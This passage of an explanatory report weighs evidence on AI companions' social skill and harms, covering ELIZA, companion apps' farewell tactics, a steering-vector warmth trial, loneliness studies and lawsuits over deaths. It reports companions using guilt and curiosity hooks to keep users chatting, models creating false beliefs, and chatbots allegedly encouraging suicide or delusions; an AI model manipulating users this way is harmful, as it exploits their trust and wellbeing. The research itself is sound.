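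There is also no clear human level for a model to reach when people disagree widely about the right answer. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 remarks in which the speaker's words may hide what they feel. Seven models identified the emotion correctly 25% of the time, compared with 54% for people. But all three human raters agreed on only 14% of the remarks. When a speaker told a sibling, "I can make dinner again, don't worry about me", one rater chose sadness, another surprise and the third joy.

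The most serious doubt is whether a model that passes a test has the ability the test is meant to measure. Ullman's transparent bag and the multiple-choice shortcut both give reason to suspect that it may not. For policy, this matters mainly when the shortcut stops working. A companion that correctly infers a user's mood affects the user in much the same way whether or not it reasons as a person would, but one that relies on a shortcut may fail without warning in an unusual situation, such as when a user describes a crisis as a joke. Regulators can test for such failures by varying the situation, without first settling what it means to understand someone.

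### Whether social skill will improve as fast as other skills

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September, according to Todd's October 2026 comparison of forecasts with results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July.

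These forecasts do not cover social skill, which may be harder to improve. A computer can check many answers in mathematics, so developers can automatically reward a model for getting them right. It is much harder to check whether a reply was what a grieving person needed, and the reply a user likes best may not be the most helpful. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in mathematics and coding does not fully carry over to theory of mind.

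Still, direct evidence shows rapid social progress. Given the same plain instructions in the employment game, GPT-4.1 did much worse than people, while GPT-5, released about four months later, did about as well as people. GPT-5 also outperformed people at creating beliefs and at rock, paper, scissors, although we do not yet know whether such gains make a model better at relationships. AI progress in general might disappoint, but that is not enough reason to expect the remaining social gaps to last. Anyone who expects them to last needs a reason specific to social skill, such as the difficulty of checking answers.

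### Why a policy of waiting needs a stated measure

Because the abilities develop unevenly, AI will not reach human-level social cognition on any single date. Suppose a law on AI companions takes effect when AI reaches that level. If the measure is creating beliefs, as tested in a simulated building, the law would have taken effect in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. If it is interpreting animated triangles, none of the nine models tested in 2026 qualified. If it is keeping up a good friendship for several years, nobody has a suitable test.

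The legislature would therefore have to say which tasks count, who the human comparison group is and how to run the test. Each choice could change the date. GPT-4.1 was either well below people or level with them in the employment game, depending on one instruction. A model that loses to a vote of ten people might beat most of them individually. The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues would help with the comparison, because it ranks a system against a representative sample of adults. But a single score for social cognition could hide the difference between a perfect result on the Director Task and a poor one on the triangles. Separate thresholds for each ability a rule covers would be more informative.

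Even a precise threshold would be of little use if regulators learned too late that a model had passed it. Sohail and colleagues collected their data on language models between August and October 2025 and published their results in August 2026, by which time companies had released several newer models. A regulator that relied on published research could be most of a year behind. To act in time, it would need to test new models itself before their release or set the threshold somewhat below the human level.

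## Which harms depend on social skill and which do not

Social AI may not need much social skill to do harm, which weakens the case for waiting until it reaches human-level social cognition. As early as the 1960s, people confided in a program that had no social cognition at all.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. The program scanned a user's sentence for words in a dictionary of keywords, some of which outranked others (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). Each keyword had templates for splitting the sentence into parts, and each template had rules for rearranging those parts into a reply.

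For example, ELIZA's template (0 YOU 0 ME) matched any sentence in which "you" came before "me", with each 0 standing for any number of words. ELIZA used it to split "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The rule for the reply was (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), where 3 stands for the third part, so ELIZA printed "What makes you think I hate you". It would have treated "you admire me" the same way. If ELIZA found no keyword, it printed a remark that would fit almost anything, or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

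Weizenbaum's best-known script for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' statements back to them. In his sample conversation, the user types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When she adds that he says she's depressed much of the time, it prints "I AM SORRY TO HEAR YOU ARE DEPRESSED". The role of therapist made it harder to notice that the program had no knowledge of the subject. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum thought users supplied the understanding that the program lacked.

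Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a machine. Weizenbaum (1967) recalls in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that she typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. In 1976 he wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

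This is anecdotal evidence, and wanting privacy is very different from being deluded. Weizenbaum also told users to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies quickly got worse when they dropped the pretense. The Eliza Archaeology project found earlier versions of the sample conversation, which indicate that he tidied it for publication and probably combined several exchanges. ELIZA shows that people may confide in a program that has no social skill, but not that they would stay attached to it for months. Weizenbaum thought the illusion could collapse if users had to make too many excuses for the program.

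### Computers as social actors

In an experiment published in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people apply social rules to ordinary computers. People tend to judge someone more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In the experiment, a computer taught participants some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other, with only ten people in each group.

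*Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, another early study, found that people with computer experience considered a computer's praise of another computer more valid than its praise of itself. They also treated different voices as different individuals. Nass and colleagues concluded that people of any age or level of experience automatically respond to computers socially.

Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2022 with 132 people, and the average rating was 5.7 in both groups. People may treat a technology socially only while it is new, or the participants may have assumed that the two computers shared data over the internet and so were polite to both. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still apply to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. The failed replication is good evidence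 against the claim that people respond socially to every computer, but weaker evidence about how they respond to AI companions.

### From human-like cues to attachment

Akbulut and colleagues draw on psychological research to explain why people attribute minds to machines. We know more about people than about anything else, so we use that knowledge to interpret whatever resembles a person. We do this more when we need to make sense of something unpredictable, or when we want company. In one study they cite, participants who had been thinking about their own loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as more human-like. A chatbot with the same abilities may therefore seem more like a person to a lonely user than to one who isn't lonely.

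The system also has to provide a cue. Akbulut and colleagues list 19 features that can make a machine seem human, including these:

| Cue | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming feelings | "I'm sad to hear you're not doing well" | A stock phrase |
| Claiming a relationship | "You're my best friend" | A stock phrase |
| Claiming to depend on the user | "I feel lonely when you're not around" | A stock phrase |
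| Having a human name or voice | Alexa | A choice by the designer |
| Remembering the user | Recalling the user's favorite band | A stored record |
| Claiming to resemble the user | "We're both extroverts" | Some knowledge of the user |

Most of these cues require little or no social skill. ELIZA produced the first when it printed that it was sorry. Skill matters more for timing them, since a companion that says it is sad when its user has good news will not seem very human.

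Once people see a system as human-like, they may come to trust it because they feel close to it. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish this from trust in a system's competence, which is reasonable if it matches what the system can do. Feeling close to a companion is not evidence that its advice is sound or that its maker will protect the user's secrets. Yet closeness encourages people to disclose more, and they may be unable to take the information back.

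The consequences depend partly on whether users attribute a mind to an AI playfully or sincerely. Shevlin cites Blake Lemoine, whom Google dismissed after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient and deserved legal representation. Lemoine was probably sincere, since he risked his job by making the claim. In a survey by Colombatto and Fleming, two-thirds of respondents at least partly agreed that ChatGPT was conscious. This is weaker evidence of sincere belief, because respondents risked nothing by agreeing.

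People who treat an AI companion as a game can still be harmed. They may tell it about an affair, for example, and its maker then holds that information.

### What companions do when users say goodbye

A company can also use simple social cues to keep people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots, and found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of records and in more than half of the conversations with the most messages.

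The audit covered six popular companion apps, with 200 farewells sent to each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, neediness, curiosity or another emotional tactic to delay the user's departure. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this. The audit can't show whether the companies intended these replies, since models can also pick up clingy language from training data. But Flourish's results show that a companion can respond to a farewell without these tactics.

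To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye and received one of six fixed replies. After a neutral reply, they stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. After the companion said it wanted "to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6. Even a reply in which the companion pretended to grab the user's arm kept people for 63 seconds.

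Many people stayed because they were curious about what the companion had to say, while others were angry and wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative reply. About 43% of them were polite to the chatbot, including one who told it to take care of itself, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. So people still extend some social courtesies to chatbots, even if they no longer do so with desktop computers.

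These tactics need hardly any social skill. Everyone in a group received the same sentence, whatever they had talked about. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Detecting the right moment is also easy. The researchers found farewells in the records by searching for 60 common expressions, much as ELIZA searched for keywords.

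The experiments show that a crude tactic can interfere with a decision to leave, but they don't show that it causes emotional dependence. Conversations lasted only an extra minute or so, and the participants were paid volunteers who had just met the companion, so the results don't show how the tactic affects someone who encounters it every night. Customers also can't be relied on to reject the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing. When 1,137 people read sample exchanges, that promise did not make them more inclined to stop using the app, although a companion pretending to grab the user did.

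### Changing a model's warmth without changing the model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating a system's warmth from its abilities. The study varied how strongly a single language model, Llama 3.1 70B, sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking version might joke, claim to have feelings or share supposed details about itself.

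A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", v, which is a set of changes to those numbers that makes the model seek a relationship. They then added a multiple of it while the model was running:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's original internal state, h′ is the adjusted one, and λ is the dose. At λ = −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it sought closeness most intensely. In a test with 297 people, the model's relationship-seeking rose steadily with the dose, while its language remained coherent.

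In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

On 100-point scales, people who used the warm versions (λ above 0) felt 10 points more understood than people who used the cold ones, 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. They did not find the warm versions any more helpful.

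The appeal of warmth faded with use. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the same month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. About 23% of participants showed this pattern. The researchers estimate that it would affect one more person for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, or one more for every 11 if the warm version also discussed personal matters.

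The warm versions had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health after a month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but a comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the political discussions helped, rather than that the personal ones did harm. That comparison is tentative because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

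The warm versions also raised belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points, though most participants still did not think AI was truly conscious. A single conversation had no such effect. Design can therefore move people toward sincerely believing that AI is conscious, even if they are skeptical at first.

Llama 3.1 70B is far smaller than the leading models, so attachment evidently doesn't require the most capable AI. But the model is still fluent and has much more social skill than ELIZA. The trial shows that warmth matters when ability is held roughly constant, but not how much stronger the effects would be with a more skillful model.

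The effects of warmth on attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and were weaker at λ = 1, perhaps because users found such intense friendliness unsettling. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28. A more perceptive system might work out how much warmth each user wants and avoid putting anyone off. The trial offers little support for this idea so far, since users noticed when the model remembered earlier conversations, but this had almost no effect on their attachment.

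### Persuasion

Harms that depend on changing someone's mind are more likely to grow with ability. A campaign that wanted to win votes through AI companions would need arguments that worked on particular users. It might get them by using a larger model, training a model to persuade, or personalizing the arguments. Larger models come with general progress in AI, but companies have to choose to train a model to persuade or to give it personal data for that purpose.

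There is some evidence that increasing model size alone has a limited effect on persuasiveness. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which each person read a single political message, and each increase in model size added less persuasive power than the one before. An AI companion, however, can exchange many messages with a person. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, also cited by Hackenburg et al., reports that conversations with AI produced lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories. This suggests that conversation could also spread false beliefs.

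Training can change a system's influence without making the model larger. For example, the steering vector in the trial by Kirk and colleagues altered both users' attachment and their beliefs about AI consciousness. The trial did not test whether attached users were easier to persuade about politics, so it doesn't show how much a warm manner would help a political campaign.

Personalization has a weaker record. Targeted advertising has had modest effects, and memory made little difference in the trial. But using personal information to persuade someone takes social skill, because the system has to work out what to do with it. In the persuasion game described earlier, o1-preview beat people only when it could see what its target knew and wanted. People who confide in AI companions may volunteer much of this information. In the trial, participants' comfort with sharing personal information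 averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions of the model, well above the other measures of attachment.

A skillful system could also influence people without their noticing. GPT-5 was already better than people at creating false beliefs in simulated characters. In the farewell experiments, the tactic that kept people longest was among those they resented least. If a system could predict which tactics a particular user would resent, it could avoid them, and the user would have less reason to complain or leave.

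### Sorting the harms

Even a system with little social skill can lead users to disclose private information, keep using it longer than they meant to, or feel guilty about neglecting it. These harms depend on human-like cues and a user inclined to respond to them, so the absence of human-level social cognition is no reason to ignore them. They may still be too mild or too rare to justify a law.

Tailored persuasion and hidden manipulation are likely to increase with social skill. So is social displacement, because a companion that understands people well is a better substitute for a friend. AI's closeness to human-level social cognition therefore matters more for these harms, although a system could become dangerously persuasive while still poor at other social tasks. Emotional dependence is harder to classify. It began to appear with a modest model, and greater skill might deepen it, but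 nobody has run a comparable trial that varied skill instead of warmth.

Greater skill could reduce other harms, particularly when a user is in crisis. De Freitas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a small percentage of companion users disclosed mental health crises and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies. Akbulut and colleagues warn that a system may respond well most of the time and then fail when someone has nowhere else to turn. A companion would be safer if it could recognize despair behind a joke or tell when a user's suspicions about a friend were unfounded. A rule that kept more perceptive models out of companion apps could therefore prolong some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

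Social skill helps users only if the company uses it for their welfare rather than to keep them talking. The study by Gong and colleagues showed that better test scores don't guarantee better support.

Better systems may also attract more people in crisis. In a made-up example, 1,000 people a month turn to an AI companion in a crisis and it fails 10% of them, or 100 people. If an improved version fails 5% but 3,000 people turn to it, it fails 150. Whether that is worse overall depends on where the additional 2,000 would have gone for help.

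## What studies and court cases show about harm so far

In trials lasting up to a month, researchers have found no clear sign that chatbots make people lonelier on average. Studies that follow users for about a year are more worrying, but they cannot show that the chatbots are responsible. The most serious claims, that chatbots contributed to deaths, come from lawsuits, and the rulings so far do not settle whether they are true.

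### Trials lasting a few weeks

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The games were a sensible comparison because they also involve typing alone on a phone or computer. Among the 155 people who finished, the Replika users were no lonelier than the game players, and the two groups gave similar answers about their friendships and sense of belonging. Replika was not especially habit-forming either. Four weeks later, 22% of its users said they had continued after the trial, compared with 62% of the game players.

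People who saw Replika as more human-like reported that it had a larger effect on their relationships with family and friends, mostly for the better. But they did not score differently on the broader questionnaire about social health. They may have noticed changes that the questionnaire missed, or they may have liked the chatbot and credited it with changes it did not cause. Guingrich and Graziano could not randomly assign people to see Replika as human-like, so this part of the study shows only a correlation.

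The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.45 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. In men's heights, that difference is about 3 centimeters.) The participants were paid to use Replika, and the researchers asked them not to tell it anything sensitive. People who choose a companion and confide in it may become more attached.

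*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a larger trial, in which eleven researchers, four of them from OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end, but they also socialized slightly less with other people. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, something other than ChatGPT, such as the holidays or the time of year, could have caused both changes.

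Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. These associations were small, and they do not show that heavy use caused the problems, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum. Someone who had a breakup halfway through the month, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result.

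The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics. People assigned to discuss personal matters finished slightly lonelier, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot, than people who could talk about anything. A design change that reduces dependence could therefore leave loneliness unchanged or make it slightly worse, and a regulator who measured only one would miss this.

In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, a chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Together with the trials above, this result makes it unlikely that a few minutes a day with a chatbot does large damage to a typical adult within a month. The trials provide much less evidence about teenagers, people who talk to an AI companion for hours, or effects that take years to develop.

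### Relief from loneliness

A conversation with a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which participants rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes on an assigned activity. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about 7 points among those who talked to a chatbot and by about the same amount among those who chatted with another person. It rose by 5 points among those who did nothing, and watching YouTube made no clear difference. Each group had only 37 to 58 people, too few to detect a small advantage of people over chatbots. The human conversations were also typed chats between strangers, which is a low standard for human company.

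De Freitas and colleagues then had 314 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week. Their loneliness averaged 37 before each conversation and 31 afterward. It also declined gradually over the week, but it declined at least as quickly among 362 people who only answered a daily question about how lonely they felt. The researchers suggest that participants may have experienced the daily check-ins as a form of care. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can briefly relieve loneliness each day, but it does not show that the relief accumulates over time.

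A two-week trial suggests that chatting with an AI companion may not reduce loneliness. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a fellow student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Sam did no better than the journal, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it.

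Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of kind words does not explain the result. Students were more likely to offer support in return when talking to a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that people feel less lonely partly because they can care for someone else. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, points out that university students have plenty of chances to meet people, and that a companion might be more valuable to an isolated older adult.

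Some uses of AI also bring people into contact with each other. In another of Dunn's studies, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with AI were more likely to have it than those who used AI for something unrelated.

### Studies lasting a year

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to feel more emotionally isolated four months later. Feeling isolated also predicted more chatbot use, so each may increase the other.

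The first result rests on a single question about emotional isolation. When the researchers used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected. Dunn attributes this to people's general sense of connection changing slowly. That is plausible, but we would also expect this pattern if lonely people turn to chatbots and the chatbots have little effect on them. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

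*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed long-term study of an actual companion app. The researchers surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI in the United States, and 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how large a part chatbots played in users' daily lives, how much users turned to them for companionship and how much they confided in them. People who scored high on these measures in the first survey tended to do so again in the second, and those who scored high in the second had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person.

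Zhang and colleagues take this as support for social displacement, in which time with a machine replaces time with people. To estimate its size, they multiplied the strengths of two associations, both measured in standard deviations. For intensity of use, the association with in-person time was −0.17, and that between in-person time and well-being was about 0.14:

indirect effect = −0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

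If one user's intensity of use was one standard deviation above another's, we would expect the heavier user's well-being to be about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of lost time with people. On a scale like IQ's, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is about 0.3 points. The study's other main estimates, which link early use to later well-being through continued use, were between −0.02 and −0.03. No individual would notice a change that small. But an average can hide large differences between people. We would see the same −0.02 if 2% of heavier users each lost a full standard deviation of well-being and the rest lost nothing.

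Zhang and colleagues write that less in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. Their estimates only weakly support "mainly". After they accounted for in-person time, the remaining association between intensity of use and well-being was about −0.06, three times the size of the part that in-person time explained. The remainder was not statistically significant, so it could be zero, but it could also be the larger part of the link.

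It is also unclear what caused what. Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen since the first. A user who moved to a new city might see fewer friends, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, all because of the move. The researchers adjusted for several differences between users, including age, relationship status and earlier well-being, but they could not adjust for everything that happened to people during the year.

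The study also lost 743 participants between the two surveys, most of whom had left Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. Participants who used chatbots most intensively at the time of the first survey, and those with higher well-being, were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a Heckman correction, which uses data from the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning and adjusts the later results. It cannot fully correct for unrecorded reasons for dropping out. The study would overstate the harm if heavy users who made new friends stopped answering, and understate it if those who became severely depressed stopped.

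About a quarter of the returning participants had stopped using Character.AI. This is some evidence that companions don't generally trap their users, although the most intensive users were more likely to have stayed. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots at least partly as company rose from 173 to 217. People can therefore start using a chatbot for something else and gradually come to see it as company.

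### How relief and displacement can both be true

The short trials and the year-long studies measure different things, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Consider an invented user whose loneliness is usually 36 on a 100-point scale. A chat with an AI companion each evening lowers it by 6 points for a few hours. But the user also starts turning down invitations, which raises their usual loneliness by 0.1 points a week. After a year, their usual loneliness is about 41, and a chat lowers it to about 35.

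A researcher who measured this user's loneliness before and after each chat would find the same relief on the last day as on the first, but a comparison of the beginning and end of the year would show that the user had become lonelier. A four-week trial would probably not detect the increase, because the user's underlying loneliness would rise by only 0.4 points in that time.

Loneliness normally pushes people to seek company, so a product that relieves it could weaken that motivation. Guingrich and Graziano found some evidence against this. After one week and after two, the Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the people who played word games. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Talking to Replika may have made people want to see their friends, or it may have left them unsatisfied.

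The effect of a companion chatbot probably depends on what it replaces. It will probably make someone feel better if they would otherwise spend the evening doing nothing. If they would otherwise call a friend, the chatbot may feel just as good that evening while the friendship slowly weakens. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but should not replace proper meals.

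This suggests that people with nobody to call have the most to gain, but the evidence about them conflicts. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier study of Character.AI users in which people with small social networks who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among the loneliest. Guingrich and Graziano found that the 31 most vulnerable people in their Replika group reported no greater social effects than the other 47, but a comparison that small could easily miss a difference.

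Comparing users of AI companions with non-users is especially misleading because lonely people are more likely to seek out companions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey in which 90% of students who used Replika were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. The survey can't be used to determine whether Replika makes students lonely, as a critic could argue, or reaches those who need it, as the company could argue. To find out, researchers would need to offer a companion to a random half of a group of isolated people and follow everyone for at least a year.

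### Lawsuits over deaths

None of these studies was designed to detect deaths, the worst harm that people attribute to chatbots. The public evidence about such cases comes largely from lawsuits, where the complaint and the company's reply are each side's claims rather than court findings.

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in 2024, at age 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. Nhando (2026) writes in *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children* that in the months before his death, a Character.AI chatbot had become his virtual romantic and sexual partner without Garcia's knowledge. In January 2026, the companies agreed in principle to settle her suit and several other families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties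 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

The settlement does not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Before the settlement, the court ruled that the chatbot was a product for the purposes of Garcia's claims about its design. It also declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains. These rulings make it easier for other families to sue, but they do not establish causation either.

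In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide and gave him instructions. He first used it for schoolwork and later told it about suicidal thoughts. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, some with more than 90% confidence, but ChatGPT never ended a conversation or alerted his parents.

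OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT and noted that its terms forbid users from asking for advice about suicide. It also said that Raine had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at 11, years before he used it, and that people close to him had ignored his appeals for help. The company says ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, but his parents allege that OpenAI designed those redirections to be easy to bypass. Their lawyer called the company's response "disturbing" and said that Raine had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

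The two accounts are partly compatible. ChatGPT could have recommended a crisis line 100 times and still have given dangerous replies in between. It may also have made a difference even though Raine had suicidal thoughts earlier, since a death can have several causes and a boy already at risk may be more easily harmed. The conversation logs record what ChatGPT wrote, but nobody can observe what Raine would have done without it.

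If the allegation about flagged messages is true, OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected a crisis, but the company had not arranged for an adequate response. Better social cognition alone would not have fixed that.

In February 2026 a California court coordinated the Raine case with eleven others against OpenAI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight cases, and three of the five concern adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 a judge allowed that suit to continue alongside a similar one in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI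 had argued the two suits were duplicates, so the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had caused any harm.

### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, following a similar suit by Florida in June. They mainly allege that the company told the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states allege ChatGPT assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. The states also argue that ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion are evidence that OpenAI tries to make users dependent, and they claim that the company collected children's data without proper consent.

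OpenAI responded that no system is perfect, that it has introduced protections for different ages, and that it will keep improving them and work with states on industry-wide policies. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* notes that the allegations alone do not establish the company's liability.

Because the main charge in these suits is deception, a court could decide that OpenAI misled parents without deciding whether ChatGPT caused any particular suicide. The number of states suing is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence, because all eight share the same lawyers and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. The complaints also rely partly on OpenAI's own disclosures and on the families' lawsuits. Still, the states might obtain internal safety tests and usage records that independent researchers have been unable to see.

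### Why rare harms need different evidence

A chatbot can be harmless or even helpful to almost everyone and still cause many deaths, so neither the research trials nor the lawsuits are enough to conclude that a chatbot is safe or that it is deadly.

Suppose that a chatbot causes one severe harm a year for every million people who use it. If r is the yearly risk to each person, the chance of seeing at least one case among n people in a year is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. With r at one in a million, this gives:

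| People followed for a year | Expected cases | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Nearly 100% |

A chatbot that severely harmed one in a million users a year would harm 1,000 people a year if it had a billion users, about as many as ChatGPT has each week. Yet a year-long trial of 1,000 people would have a 99.9% chance of including no cases. The actual trials were far shorter. A four-week trial of that size would have about a one in 13,000 chance of including a case.

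A small trial that finds no severe harm is not very reassuring. If 1,000 people used a chatbot for a year and none were severely harmed, researchers could be 95% confident only that the yearly risk was below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, 3 million out of a billion users would be severely harmed each year.

Reports of deaths have the opposite weakness, because some users would have died anyway. Worldwide, a little under 100 people per million die by suicide each year. At that rate, just under 100,000 of a billion users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have discussed their distress with a chatbot shortly before. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies about chatbots' alleged role in at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Those deaths are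 a good reason to investigate, but counting them cannot show whether chatbots have raised the suicide rate.

Larger trials would not solve this problem. If chatbots raised deaths from 100 to 101 per million people a year, a billion users would suffer 1,000 additional deaths a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need to follow about 1.6 billion people with chatbots and another 1.6 billion without them for a year.

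Rare benefits are as hard to detect as rare harms. Fang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that chatbots may sometimes help prevent suicide. If a chatbot saved one user in a million each year, no ordinary trial would detect it, and court cases would not reveal it because nobody sues over a death that was prevented. We therefore do not know whether chatbots have caused more suicides than they have prevented. A company would still have good reason to fix replies that endanger people, since it could do so without removing whatever helps others.

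Researchers can learn more by studying events that are more common than deaths. They could simulate users who describe suicidal thoughts in many ways and count how often a chatbot gives a dangerous reply. If it did so once in every 1,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 would produce about ten examples, and the company could examine what went wrong in each. With privacy safeguards, companies could also let independent researchers examine real conversations that their systems have flagged, to see how the chatbot replied and whether its replies improved after a change to the product. Such studies would not prove what caused a particular death, but they could find a dangerous fault before it comes to light in a lawsuit.

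## Whether correction gets harder once people are attached

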